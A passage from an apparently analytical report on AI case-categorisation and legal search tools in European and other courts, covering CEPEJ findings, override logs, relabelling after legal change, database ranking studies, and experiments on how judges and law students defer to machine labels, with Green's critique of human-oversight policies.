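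The group examined uses that included better routing, but nobody identified a need for AI to help decide cases. Many of the other needs were for better case-management software. A court that asks its staff before buying anything may therefore find that it needs a different product.

The group also developed criteria for judging each project, covering ethics, law, technical feasibility, cost and usefulness. The criteria separate gains in quality from gains in efficiency. The group recommended applying them throughout a tool's life, up to its abandonment if necessary, and proposed that a monitoring committee of judges, scientists and other court staff apply them. A court that sets up such a committee should put in writing whether the committee can order a tool's withdrawal or only recommend it.

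The Cour de cassation and its Italian, Spanish and Estonian counterparts have been trying out CEPEJ's 29-question assessment tool since September 2024. They chose low-risk projects, including one that automatically sorts cases for allocation to chambers. CEPEJ does not say which court's system this is, and its January 2025 account gives no results. Because the tool is a self-assessment, any results would need an outside check.

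### OLGA in Stuttgart and Socrates in Brazil

The higher regional court in Stuttgart has thousands of cases about false exhaust values for diesel engines, and the complaints often exceed 100 pages. Since 2022 it has used OLGA, short for *Oberlandesgerichts-Assistent* ("higher regional court assistant"), to analyse the cases and classify them by their facts. CEPEJ listed OLGA as functional in February 2025 and credited it with saving costs and improving efficiency. CEPEJ's short descriptions give no figures for either and do not cover who labelled the data, how judges tested the system or whether they can move a case to another group.

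Testing a system for mass claims is harder than the number of cases suggests. If one law firm files 200 nearly identical complaints, the court learns little more from testing OLGA on all of them than from testing it on one, so the exceptions matter more. Suppose most claimants bought their cars before the emissions scandal became public, but one bought a car a year later. If the software puts this claim in the standard group, the judge could overlook the question of what the buyer knew. The test set should therefore include many such exceptions, chosen by judges who have handled these claims.

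Brazil's Superior Court of Justice uses a system called Socrates, which examines each incoming appeal along with earlier decisions in the same case. It recommends legislation and precedents as well as sorting appeals. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *Εφαρμογές ΤΝ στα δικαστικά συστήματα* (2026), a copy of CEPEJ's list of tools, describes Socrates as a functional system from 2019 for judges and clerks.

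A fair test of Socrates would compare its recommendations with the precedents that judges chose in a set of appeals without the software's help. Judges who have seen the recommendations may cite a precedent because the software suggested it.

The status "functional" is also weak evidence that judges rely on a tool every day. In February 2025 CEPEJ gave that status to a French tool for finding inconsistencies between the Cour de cassation's chambers and between lower courts. Three months earlier, the Union syndicale des magistrats had said that what appears to be the same tool was still in training. CEPEJ gets most of its information from a network of national representatives, who may not all use "functional" in the same way.

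### Learning from overrides

Once the system is in use, every override indicates a possible error. A useful log of overrides records the document, the old and new labels, the date, the software and taxonomy versions, and a short reason for the change. Without the version numbers, nobody can tell whether an update fixed a problem or caused it.

The Cour de cassation already works in a similar way when it removes personal details from judgments before publication. According to the union, about 20 annotators check and correct the software's work by hand, and their corrections help improve it. They check every document, which is realistic when a missed name could expose someone's identity. Most categorisation systems will have to rely on users to correct wrong labels when they happen to notice them.

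A low number of overrides can mean that the labels are good or that few people check them. Suppose a system assigns 10,000 labels and users correct 100. Legal experts then check a random sample of 400 from the remaining 9,900 and find 20 (5%) wrong. That suggests about 495 uncorrected errors among the 9,900. If all 100 corrections were right, users caught only about one error in six. The 1% override rate alone would have made the system look much more accurate than it was.

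Users can also use the log to find problems with the categories. If one clerk changes "harassment" to "stalking" and another changes it back, retraining won't help until legal experts clarify the definitions. Experts should review overrides before they enter the training data, or the software may learn one clerk's misunderstanding.

Users can't override a label they never see, so a search page should let them report a judgment they expected to find but didn't. The report should include the search terms, since these may show that lawyers use a word the taxonomy lacks.

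An override log could also reveal which judges most often disagree with the software. CEPEJ lists profiling of judges among the risks of AI in the courts. For most purposes the log needs only the user's role, such as "appeal judge" or "registry clerk". If investigators need names, the court can store them separately and restrict access.

### Relabelling when the law changes

A correct label can become outdated. Palmirani proposes letting a judgment have different labels for different periods. In her example, labels for European citizenship should reflect dates such as Malta's accession to the EU and Britain's departure. A lawyer working on an old residence dispute needs the category that applied at the time, which may differ from the one needed to advise a client today.

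When a category changes, the database should keep the old label with an end date instead of deleting it. If parliament creates an offence of stalking, for example, legal experts can add the new category and search the old "harassment" judgments for ones that would now belong there. They then label new examples, have the developers retrain the software, and test it on judgments from before and after the change. Palmirani also recommends telling users about legal changes that affect the categories, because a search that returned 40 judgments in May could return 65 in June.

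Appeals can have a similar effect. Palmirani notes that a constitutional or supreme court ruling can retroactively change the relevance of earlier citations. If a supreme court overturns an influential judgment, every later decision that relied on it may need a warning. A system that reviews only new judgments would leave the old ones looking as authoritative as before.

Software can also become outdated when a court reorganises. If the Cour de cassation moved insurance disputes from one civil chamber to another, software trained on past routing would keep sending them to the old chamber, because nearly all the disputes in its training data went there. A court can avoid much of this problem by having the software predict only the subject and keeping a separate table that links subjects to chambers. Staff could then change one line in the table instead of waiting for the developers to retrain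 the software.

CEPEJ's advisory board recommends rules on how much weight each decision should have in the training data and how long it should stay there. An old judgment can remain in the database for historical research after the court removes it from the training set.

### Audits and withdrawal

The court learns of overrides and legal changes one at a time, so it can miss a slow decline. The board therefore recommends regular audits of the data and the models. Any single user would struggle to notice the drop of up to 3 points that Ovcharov found on recent decisions, but an annual test with a large enough sample could detect it.

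Each audit needs fresh judgments, because developers who see the same test every year will gradually adapt the software to it. A few judgments from earlier audits are still useful for comparison over time. A court should also test the system between scheduled audits after a major law reform, a software update or a sudden rise in complaints.

France's DataJust project shows that a government can abandon a legal AI system. In March 2020 a decree authorised a two-year experiment to extract compensation amounts from court decisions and other sources for a reference guide to personal injury awards. According to the union, critics feared that DataJust would make justice uniform and less human. The developers also struggled to decide which data to include, and the database appeared to be biased. The justice ministry ended development in January 2022, shortly before the experiment was due to finish.

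DataJust was easier to abandon than a working categorisation system would be, because it was still an experiment and the decree had set a time limit. A court that has sorted its filings by machine for ten years may no longer have anyone who knows its 200 subject codes. CEPEJ's board wants courts to maintain alternatives to AI, which for routing means keeping people in practice. Clerks could route one filing in 50 by hand without seeing the software's suggestion, which would also give the auditors an independent comparison.

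The court must also decide what to do with the labels that a withdrawn system has already assigned. Deleting them could leave thousands of judgments impossible to find by category, but keeping them would preserve the errors that led to the withdrawal. A sensible compromise is to mark them as unverified and have legal experts check them, starting with the categories that had the most errors. This is possible only if the database records which version of the software assigned each label.

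### CEPEJ's 2026 findings

By June 2026 CEPEJ had listed 176 digital tools for courts, 51 of which it added in 2025. Of the new tools, 14 help sort or allocate cases or automate workflow, and nine help search or review documents. Some tools belong to more than one category.

CEPEJ found that developers of judicial AI often pursue the technology for its own sake instead of starting with a clearly defined problem, so the tools do not always meet the needs of users or institutions. CEPEJ doesn't name the tools or cite a survey of users, so the finding is an expert judgement and does not show how common the problem is. The survey at the Cour de cassation makes the finding more plausible, since many staff there needed better case-management software more than AI. The Union syndicale des magistrats likewise told the Senate that court staff faced repeated computer failures every day, and that any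 discussion of AI should include an audit of the existing systems.

CEPEJ describes eight of the tools added in 2025 individually, but it explains what users contributed in only a few cases. In Bulgaria, judges chose the decisions used to train a system that analyses case law and drafts documents. Ukraine's database of Supreme Court legal positions was designed around the needs of legal practitioners, though CEPEJ does not explain how the developers identified those needs. None of the eight descriptions includes an accuracy figure.

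CEPEJ also found that countries do not systematically collect and analyse data on the effects of AI in their courts. It reports that AI seems to make legal work faster, but that there is no evidence so far that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. Courts have too little data to detect such improvements, even if they have occurred.

A single court can start to fill this gap without a national programme. It has to begin before the software is introduced, because once everyone uses the new system, the court can no longer measure how well people worked without it. For a routing tool, it could record for three months how long staff take to route a filing and how many filings end up in the wrong chamber. For a database, it could ask a group of judges and lawyers to research the same ten questions before the release and a year after it.

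## What does a legal expert need in order to stay autonomous?

Palmirani describes the legal expert's autonomy mainly as access to legal information without barriers. A fuller definition is the ability to find the law on a question, form a view of it, and answer for that view. Search software can save a judge or lawyer time, but they may read only what it ranked first. This can weaken the first two abilities, while the expert remains fully responsible for an opinion that rests on somebody else's selection.

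### A lawyer's independence and a judge's

A lawyer's professional independence mainly protects the client. Delacroix (2018), in *Computer Systems Fit for the Legal Profession?*, traces lawyers' special responsibility to the vulnerability of the people who consult them. Someone accused of murder or going through a divorce can lose control over how others define them, and a careless lawyer can make this worse. Delacroix also points out that many legal problems cannot be described neutrally, because stating them involves a value judgement. Software that seems to settle how to describe a problem lets a lawyer pass that responsibility on. For example, if software files a client's papers under "unpaid loan", the lawyer may never ask whether a relative pressured the client into signing.

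A judge's independence is constitutional. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone the right to an independent and impartial tribunal, so this independence exists for the parties' benefit and a judge cannot waive it for convenience. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025) warn that direct or indirect pressure to follow AI recommendations can undermine judicial independence.

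A law firm can normally tell its lawyers which database to use, but a ministry that made judges use a single ranking it controlled would raise a constitutional problem, even if every judgment on the list was sound. Errors also spread differently. If one lawyer misses a precedent, the other side may find it, but if the judge and both lawyers rely on the same ranking and it misses the precedent, perhaps nobody in the courtroom will know it exists.

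### How a search page steers without deciding

Lawyers can read the 200th search result, but few do. The first judgments they open also shape what they do next by supplying the words for the second search and the citations to follow. The ABA Journal, a US magazine for lawyers, warned that the first results of a keyword search "will frame the rest of your research".

Categories steer researchers in a similar way. Mart (2017), in *The Algorithm as a Human Artifact*, describes the 1890s classification behind the US database Westlaw. It divides contract law into formation, interpretation, performance and breach, much as law schools still teach it. Researchers in newer fields such as civil rights have sometimes found it more of a hindrance than a help. A lawyer with a new kind of claim must first guess which old heading an editor or program would have put it under.

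Predictions can also discourage arguments that have failed before. Delacroix notes that cases with a low predicted chance of success are unlikely to reach court, although case law often changes only after a series of unsuccessful cases has drawn dissent. A ranking that favours winning arguments could have the same effect, because the next lawyer would not see, for example, that three judges had nearly accepted a losing argument.

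### Mart's comparison of six databases

Mart, then director of the law library at the University of Colorado, tested how much the choice of database affects which cases a lawyer sees. She wrote 50 keyword searches, such as "administrative search 4th amendment warrant requirement", and had research assistants run each one in Casetext, Fastcase, Google Scholar, Lexis Advance, Ravel and Westlaw. Each search covered only the reported cases of one federal jurisdiction, so the six databases searched almost identical collections. The assistants recorded the top ten results each time, 3,000 in all, and judged whether each case could help with a stated legal question.

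On average, 40% of the cases appeared in only one database's top ten, and another 25% appeared in two. Mart says in her summary that about 7% appeared in all six, though her detailed results could also mean that 7% appeared in five or six. The total number of results varied even more, with one search finding 25 cases in one database and 1,730 in another.

The assistants judged 67% of Westlaw's top ten results relevant, 57% of Lexis Advance's, and between 40% and 45% for each of the other four. Mart suggests that Westlaw may lead partly because it has long invested in classification by people. If so, these categories help lawyers find ordinary claims, although they can also hide new kinds of claim.

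The relevance scores are less reliable than the overlap figures, which count how many lists each case appears in and so don't depend on anyone's opinion. When all five assistants judged the same searches, their agreement had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50, below the 0.667 minimum mentioned earlier. The searches were also deliberately simple first attempts, which a real researcher would refine.

The same search can return different results later, even if the law has not changed. Mart ran one search, on the right to receive information, in four of the databases in 2013 and again in 2016. Seven of Lexis Advance's ten results were new, although all seven cases were already in the database in 2013. Google Scholar returned the same ten cases in a different order. A lawyer who repeats a search to check earlier work may therefore be checking it against a different ranking.

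The percentages are out of date because they describe products from before 2017. LexisNexis bought Ravel in June 2017, and language models have since changed how people search. The general warning is still relevant. Harvard Library Innovation Lab's *Mysterious Search Algorithms* (2023) revisited the experiment to caution researchers against assuming that a list of results is comprehensive.

### What each safeguard prevents

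A legal expert needs unfiltered access to the whole collection, so that they can still find a judgment that the system has labelled wrongly or ranked low. A supposedly full list that stops after 1,000 results isn't enough.

If the page states its ranking criteria, users are less likely to mistake popularity for authority. Companies often treat their ranking methods as trade secrets, but Mart argues that they can explain the main factors without revealing the methods. Casetext told her that it used keyword frequency, citation count, date and jurisdiction, and LexisNexis supplied more information after she raised the subject with a representative. Fastcase let users change the weight of each factor. A lawyer looking for a new line of argument could, for instance, reduce the weight of citations, which favour older cases.

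Explanations prevent blind acceptance only if the reader can use them. Palmirani recommends different levels of explanation for different users. A judge needs to see the passage that led to the label "negligence" and the definition of that category. An auditor needs the model version and test results. A litigant without a lawyer needs to know that the label does not decide the case. Of the three, perhaps only the auditor could use a table of word weights.

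Showing each label's source and date stops users from mistaking a program's guess for a registry's decision, or an old label for a current one. Palmirani proposes recording this information with each label, but that helps readers only if the information appears on the screen. The date matters most after a change in the law, because it shows whether anyone has reviewed the label since.

Warnings about gaps prevent the illusion of completeness described earlier. When Mart wrote, for example, Google Scholar left out unreported cases, so a search there could miss a decision that another database held. A useful warning is specific, such as "no decisions from regional courts before 2012". A general notice that results may be incomplete appears on every search, so users soon stop reading it.

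Overriding a label should be easy, so that people don't keep one they believe is wrong just because changing it takes too long. A judge should be able to ignore a label or reorder a list at once, since this affects only that judge's screen. A correction that changes the label for everyone should go to the court's legal experts first.

### One search page, before and after

In the imaginary court from earlier, a committee controls the software but judges see only 20 decisions. One judge must decide whether a food courier is an employee, and searches for "courier employee". The collection contains 214 judgments with those words.

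| Part of the page | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of results | 20 judgments, with no total | "20 of 214 judgments", with a link to all 214 |
| Order | "Most relevant first" | "Ranked by matching words and number of citations", with an option to sort by date |
| Label on the first result | "Self-employed" | "Self-employed. Assigned by software, March 2024. Not checked by a legal expert." |
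| Explanation | None | The paragraph behind the label, and the definition of the category |
| Gaps | None | "31 of the 214 judgments have no employment label." |
| Override | A request form for the supplier | One button to hide the label, and another to propose a correction |

On the old page, 18 of the 20 judgments treat couriers as self-employed, and the judge could reasonably take that as settled law. On the new page, the judge sorts all 214 judgments by date and finds a supreme court ruling from June 2025 that a courier was an employee. It had ranked 140th because few later judgments have cited it so far. The labels on the older judgments date from 2024, so nobody has reviewed them in light of the ruling.

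The judge may still find that this courier is self-employed, because the facts may differ from those in the supreme court case. But the judge has now read the ruling and can explain the difference, and the losing party can challenge that explanation on appeal.

The new page is more crowded. A designer could put the explanation behind a click, but the total, the ranking criteria and the source of each label need to stay in view, because a judge who does not suspect a problem has no reason to click.

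### Is unfiltered access useless without ranking?

Unfiltered access is of little use for reading through a register as large as Ukraine's, and users also want shorter lists. One of the 22 legal professionals interviewed for *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing* asked the designers of a document comparison tool to show fewer results at once, because "less would be more".

Even without a relevance score, a list sorted by date favours recent decisions, and one sorted by court favours senior judges. To stay autonomous, a legal expert needs to be able to choose among several orders and look beyond the first page of any of them. Mart advised running several searches in several sources, since a case that one ranking misses may be near the top of another. But Westlaw and Lexis Advance were the most expensive of the six databases, and a small firm may be able to afford only one.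 Several rankings within one database would give that firm some of the same protection.

Unfiltered access also lets a judge check a ranking. Suppose the judge in the courier case reads the top 20 judgments and then 20 chosen at random from the other 194. If 10 of those 194 reach the opposite result, the random sample has about a 67% chance of including at least one of them. If 20 do, the chance is about 90%. The sample can still miss a single crucial precedent, so the judge also needs the list by date and the citations. The check takes an afternoon at most, but it is possible only if the software lets the judge open all 214 judgments.

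### CEPEJ's guidelines of December 2025

CEPEJ adopted its guidelines for courts at a plenary meeting on 4 and 5 December 2025. They cover generative AI, which produces new text, so they do not directly address older software that only assigns labels. They do cover a court that uses a large language model to assign labels, and CEPEJ lists collections of case law organised by case type and subject among the suitable uses. In an October 2025 survey, 46% of respondents from 33 member states confirmed that generative AI was used in courts, most often to summarise documents or help with editing.

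Three of the guidelines protect judges directly:

- Judges should keep the right to opt out of receiving AI suggestions.
- AI outputs are never binding, and judges do not have to use them.
- Judges do not have to give specific reasons for departing from an AI recommendation.

The last rule removes a reason for busy judges to accept suggestions. Without it, a judge might have to write a paragraph every time she rejected a suggestion and nothing when she accepted one. She must still give reasons for the judgment itself. The rule also limits the override log described earlier, which records a short reason for each change. A court can ask a clerk why he relabelled a filing, but a judge who disregards a suggestion should be free to leave the reason blank.

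The opt-out has two weaknesses. CEPEJ also recommends that judges should not have to do anything to activate the system, and that procedural law should determine its use in advance. Together, these provisions suggest that the software would be on by default and judges would have to take the trouble to opt out. Opting out of suggestions also does little for a judge whose only search page ranks everything by machine, so that judge needs another way to search.

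CEPEJ also warns of a "bubble effect". A judge impressed by how well the software seems to work may come to trust its case law and summaries too much, stop consulting the original databases and disregard the underlying documents. CEPEJ wants training to prevent this, and encourages judges to be critical of what the software proposes and even to dissent from it. But checking the database is an independent check only if the database finds cases without relying on the same software. If the same model labelled the judgments and wrote the summary, the search and the summary may omit the same precedent.

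Some of CEPEJ's technical advice is easy to apply to a search page. It recommends checking legal citations automatically, naming the specific source of each generated statement, and alerting users when the software cannot verify something against an authoritative database. It also advises against designing models to be as persuasive as possible. Its recommendation that courts use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making is much harder to meet. Nobody can yet fully trace how a large language model reaches an answer, so a strict reading would exclude most of the tools that the guidelines cover. A court can more realistically require evidence that a judge can check, such as the passage behind each label.

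CEPEJ proposes introducing these tools in phases. The second phase includes collections organised by subject. The third includes suggestions of case law for a particular dispute, and requires a positive evaluation of the earlier phases and a plan for switching back. Parties should also have the right to know which parts of a decision AI helped with. If that includes the search for precedents, a losing party would know to look for precedents that the ranking left out.

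### Which tasks would lawyers keep for people?

*Interface Design* asked its 22 participants in 2025 which challenging task they would not want AI to do. The group included lawyers, general counsel and legal academics, with an average of 16.5 years in the profession, but no sitting judge. Even if AI could write a strong draft, many would not hand over the final version of a legal text, because they are personally responsible for it. Others insisted that a person review everything before it leaves the office.

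Several legal experts kept for themselves the work that depends on relationships or strategy, such as building a client's trust, setting goals, or deciding what to share with the other side. One did not want to rely on AI to read judicial opinions, because a summary can miss nuances and hide openings for an argument. A few set no absolute limits as long as a person stayed in charge, and one of them considered using AI an ethical obligation to clients.

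The researchers also showed the participants a reading tool that fades less important words to grey but leaves the full text on the page. Of those who compared it with AI summaries, ten preferred the grey text and four the summaries. Supporters liked being able to check what the software had faded, and one complained that with a summary "I don't know what got left out". A search page could likewise keep low-ranked judgments visible instead of removing them.

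Even with the text visible, nine participants worried about missing small but decisive words, and one called the tool "totally useless" because a lawyer has to read every word. Another would not use it for a first reading. A court could similarly let judges hide all labels until they have read a judgment and formed their own view of it.

The participants saw demonstrations with research papers instead of legal texts, and 22 volunteers cannot represent a profession. Still, the researchers' list of tasks reserved for people does not include searching for judgments or sorting them. Participants were asked about challenging tasks, so they may not have thought of routine searches. Lawyers may also regard search as preparation and want to keep only the work that follows for themselves, although they can build an argument only from the judgments that the search finds.

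## Do legal experts keep their own judgement once a machine has sorted the material?

A judge who can open all 214 judgments on couriers may still accept whatever label the system gave the first one. Article 14 of the AI Act lets the people who oversee a high-risk system override it, but only experiments can show whether they override the right labels.

Experts who agree with a machine may be deferring to it or reaching the same conclusion themselves, so a high rate of agreement or a low number of overrides cannot show whether they keep their own judgement. Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. To tell deference from agreement, researchers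 need a comparison group without the software and cases where the software is wrong. People over-rely on a machine when they accept its wrong answer in a case they would have got right alone.

### Law students checking machine labels

The experiment closest to legal categorisation is the traffic-stop project mentioned earlier. In *Can GPT Alleviate the Burden of Annotation?* (2023), Gray, Savelka and colleagues had two law students label the sentences of 100 US court opinions. Each label named a fact that might justify suspecting a driver of carrying drugs, such as nervous behaviour or unusual travel plans. In half of the opinions, every sentence came with a label suggested by GPT-4 or an older OpenAI model, and the students could accept or change it. A legal expert labelled 60 of the opinions for comparison.

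GPT-4 alone matched the expert on 80% of sentences. The students matched the expert on 90% with its suggestions and 91% without them, so the suggestions made almost no difference to accuracy. The students said they worked faster with them, but the researchers had only anecdotal evidence of this.

Gray and colleagues conclude that the students did not follow GPT-4 blindly, because they agreed with it on only 86% of sentences. But the students still left between 30% and 50% of GPT-4's errors in place, assuming that the percentages apply to the same sentences. If GPT-4 was wrong on 20 sentences in 100 and the students changed only 14 labels, at least 6 errors remained. At most about 10 remained, because only about 10 of the students' final labels were wrong. Students without suggestions made about as many errors, so the remaining errors may reflect hard sentences more than deference to GPT-4.

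Two students are a very small sample, and about 90% of the sentences contained no relevant fact, which makes high agreement easy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger, randomised experiment with 66 law students. A court can give a default judgment when the defendant does not respond. In Californian debt cases, court staff must first check a list of requirements, such as whether the creditor sued in time, and mark each one "satisfied" or "not satisfied". Some students did this alone, while others had an AI assistant that recommended an answer for each requirement and cited passages from the case file.

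The assistant raised average accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time per requirement by 26%. The table leaves out two requirements that every case met.

| Requirement | Students alone | Students with the assistant | Assistant alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date, and claim made in time | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Balance when the original lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 95% | 94% |
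| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Amounts consistent with the original complaint | 90% | 91% | 93% |

Students who used the assistant caught most of its mistakes. In a few cases, though, they accepted a wrong recommendation on a requirement for which students working alone had found the right answer. The gains from accepting good advice outweighed these losses.

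The students worked in favourable conditions, with 80 minutes of training and up to ten minutes per case, while attorneys at the Los Angeles court that helped design the study have about four minutes. The court had also rejected none of a sample of 92 requests on these grounds, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment. The experiment cannot show whether an assistant would help such busy staff more than it helped the students, or whether they would check its work less.

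### Judges and risk scores

Judges, mostly in the United States, have long received computed scores for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews the research on how judges use these scores. The review found that judges often overrode them, and it found no sign of over-reliance. In Virginia, the scores' influence on sentencing declined over time.

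In the first randomised field trial, with a sample of 1,891, judges followed the recommendations 70% of the time. Their error rates about reoffending did not differ significantly with and without the scores. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Harvard Gazette, 2024) describes the results as one judge's track record, so the trial is weaker evidence about judges in general than its size suggests.

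Frequent overrides can still be poor decisions. Another study in the review compared 62 judges with an algorithm and found that some did better than its recommendations. These judges paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. The weaker judges were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of how a defendant will behave. Overrides can also introduce bias as well as remove it. In Virginia, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences when judges departed from the recommendation.

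Dyevre and Shahvaroughi left out research on case classification, so their findings may not apply to it. A judge setting bail knows that the score is advice on a decision the judge must make. A topic label, however, is already in place when the judge starts searching, and the procedure has no step where the judge accepts or rejects it.

### How suggestions change the labels

People without legal training have followed machine labels much more closely. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers labelled quotations from community conversations, mainly about Covid-19 and vaccination. The evidence is indirect, but the task resembles assigning several topics to a judgment. Among workers who saw no suggestions, a majority agreed with GPT-4 on only 40% of the labels it had assigned. Among those who saw GPT-4's labels first, the figure was between 81%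 and 87%. Seeing the labels didn't make workers faster, but they felt more confident.

The overlap was still at least 81% when workers were told that the suggestions came from AI, so a note such as "assigned by software" may not make readers sceptical.

The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show. Without suggestions, the workers found four quotations in which people based their vaccine decision on data, but with suggestions they found 19. A court that counted hate speech cases from labels reviewed in this way could get a similarly distorted total.

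A court could also overestimate its software's accuracy. GPT-4 had an average F1 of 0.47 against the independent labels but 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its output had not changed. Legal experts who build a reference set should therefore work without seeing the labels of the system the court plans to test.

Legal expertise does not fully protect a person's judgement from a machine's influence. In *Closing the Loop* (2023), legal experts decided whether social media posts were sponsored, some with the help of explanations written by a GPT model. Agreement among the experts rose by 19% with the explanations. The study also found some signs that the experts were drawn towards the model's answers, which may account for part of the extra agreement.

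Suggestions may do less harm when a task has clear rules. *Quality and Efficiency of Manual Annotation* (2023), a study of linguistic labelling, found that working from scratch took almost 1.7 times as long as correcting a program's output, and that correcting did not reduce quality. Labelling a document "judgment" or "order" is closer to that task. A court should expect reviewers to move towards the machine's suggestions when they decide whether a judgment introduces a new principle, because that decision is more like the crowdworkers' task.

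### When a reviewer adds errors

Suppose software assigns 1,000 labels and 50 are wrong. A reviewer corrects 30 of these but wrongly changes 19 of the 950 correct ones. That leaves 20 old errors and 19 new ones, so the reviewer's 49 changes reduce the number of errors only from 50 to 39.

This reviewer corrects 60% of wrong labels and wrongly changes 2% of correct ones. The table shows what happens if those rates stay the same while the software improves.

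| Wrong labels before review | Corrected | Correct labels spoiled | Wrong labels after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 32 | 19 | 19 | 32 |
| 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

Let *e* be the software's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct labels that the reviewer wrongly changes. Review reduces errors only if *c* × *e* is greater than *f* × (1 − *e*), which means that *e* must be greater than *f* / (*c* + *f*). Here that threshold is 0.02 / 0.62, or about 3.2%. Below that error rate, the court's labels would be more accurate without the review.

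The rates would probably change. Reviewers who rarely find an error become less vigilant, so they would correct a smaller share of the errors. They might also come to trust the software so much that they stop changing labels. They would then introduce no errors of their own, but the court would be paying for a review that has no effect.

A reviewer who is less accurate than the software can still improve the result if the two make different mistakes. On debtors' addresses, the students in Worledge and colleagues' study scored 85% alone and the assistant scored 89%, but together they scored 92%. On the consistency of the amounts, the students seem to have made the assistant's answers slightly worse, as it scored 93% alone and 91% with them. The gain and the loss are both too small to be certain.

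Reviewers who check only the labels that the software flags as uncertain, as in the earlier example of novel judgments, also change fewer correct labels to wrong ones. Suppose the software flags 100 of the 1,000 labels, including 30 of the 50 errors. The same reviewer, checking only those 100, would correct 18 errors and introduce one or two. That would leave about 33 errors, fewer than after a review of all 1,000.

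The calculation assumes that each judgment has one correct label, so it does not cover the defensible disagreements discussed earlier. A court could use such figures to decide how clerks check labels, but not to limit a judge's freedom to disregard the labels.

### Green's case against oversight policies

Many policies let a government agency use a risky algorithm as long as a person oversees it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. As a result, he argues, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable without fixing them, and let agencies and suppliers shift responsibility to the person overseeing the system. Green would require agencies to justify using the algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to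 public review before adoption.

Suppose a supplier offers to sell a court some software that gets half of its subject labels wrong, as the models in Ovcharov's Ukrainian test did. When the court's managers object, the supplier replies that a clerk will confirm every label. That persuades the managers to approve the purchase, but nobody has tested how many wrong labels a clerk can catch in a day.

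Research on public opinion supports Green's concern about legitimacy. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions, with 7,651 participants. Participants saw decisions by algorithms as less fair than decisions by people. The gap disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even minimally, though the effect was stronger in some groups than in others. A court could therefore gain public trust even if its reviewer barely looks at the labels.

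Courts have made a similar assumption about lawyers. After more than 1,500 cases involving AI "hallucinations" (false statements, such as citations of cases that do not exist), courts have told lawyers to review AI-assisted filings carefully and independently. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) analysed the New York courts' rules and argues that these rules substitute a process for evidence. Williams wants shared measures of error and maintained benchmarks, so that lawyers know how much checking a tool needs.

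The experiments with law students count against the broadest version of Green's claim, that people cannot oversee machines, because the students corrected many of the machine's errors. But the students had training, time and a clear task, and the policies Green criticises often guarantee none of these. His demand for evidence is easier to defend than the broad claim.

### What effective oversight needs

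The EDPS accepts much of Green's argument. It warns that relying on human operators as the last safeguard can legitimise defective systems, and it calls for institutional review, such as public evaluation and approval before deployment. It would also ban any system that violates fundamental rights. Unlike Green, the EDPS focuses mainly on improving oversight.

The researchers who met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, in summer 2025 took a similar approach. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025) defines oversight as monitoring and intervening to reduce risks sufficiently. It treats oversight as the last of several safeguards and names four factors its effectiveness depends on. The examples below apply these factors to a clerk who checks labels.

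| Condition | What the clerk needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic access | The judgment, the passage behind the label and the category's definition | The screen shows only the label and a confidence score |
| Causal power | The ability to change the label permanently | The next update restores the old label |
| Self-control | Enough rest and concentration to judge each label properly | The clerk approves the last 200 labels of the day without reading |
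| Fitting intentions | The aim of getting the labels right | The manager rewards only the number of labels checked |

The EDPS gives examples of such failures outside the courts. Poland's employment offices used software to sort job seekers into three groups. Advisers had the formal power to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent debt notices to welfare recipients, staff could in theory stop a wrong notice, but performance targets put volume before accuracy.

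Langer and colleagues want organisations to measure oversight and improve it repeatedly. Their proposed measures include how often overseers detect wrong outputs, how long a correction takes, and how the system performs with and without oversight. This last measure would meet Green's demand most directly, and would reveal a reviewer who adds as many errors as they remove. But the seminar's participants did not decide how effective oversight must be to count as sufficient, because that is a value judgement.

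### Time pressure, blame and loss of skill

Checking 1,000 labels at 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours. If a court buys the software to save staff time, its managers may plan for five seconds per label, which is enough to read the label but not the judgment itself. The EDPS cites research from aviation, where time pressure makes people less likely to look for information that contradicts a computer. This evidence is indirect, but a registry with a backlog is also under time pressure.

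Fear of blame can also discourage clerks from overriding labels they doubt. If they change a correct label, the mistake is their own, but they can blame the software for a wrong label they leave in place.

The clerk may still get the blame if a wrong label causes serious harm. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", who absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation, as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If an urgent filing reaches the wrong chamber and a party misses a deadline, the log will record that a clerk confirmed the label, but not that the clerk had 700 others to confirm that day. The EDPS recommends that investigators look at workload, procedures and design before they blame an individual.

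Loss of skill is harder to assess because none of these experiments with law students or judges measured it. Worledge and colleagues' sessions, for example, lasted four hours. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem of organisations automating a task because the machine does it better, then asking a person to check that the machine is doing it well. The EDPS cites the 2009 Air France crash, in which the autopilot disengaged and the pilots, who lacked training for that situation, could not recover control.

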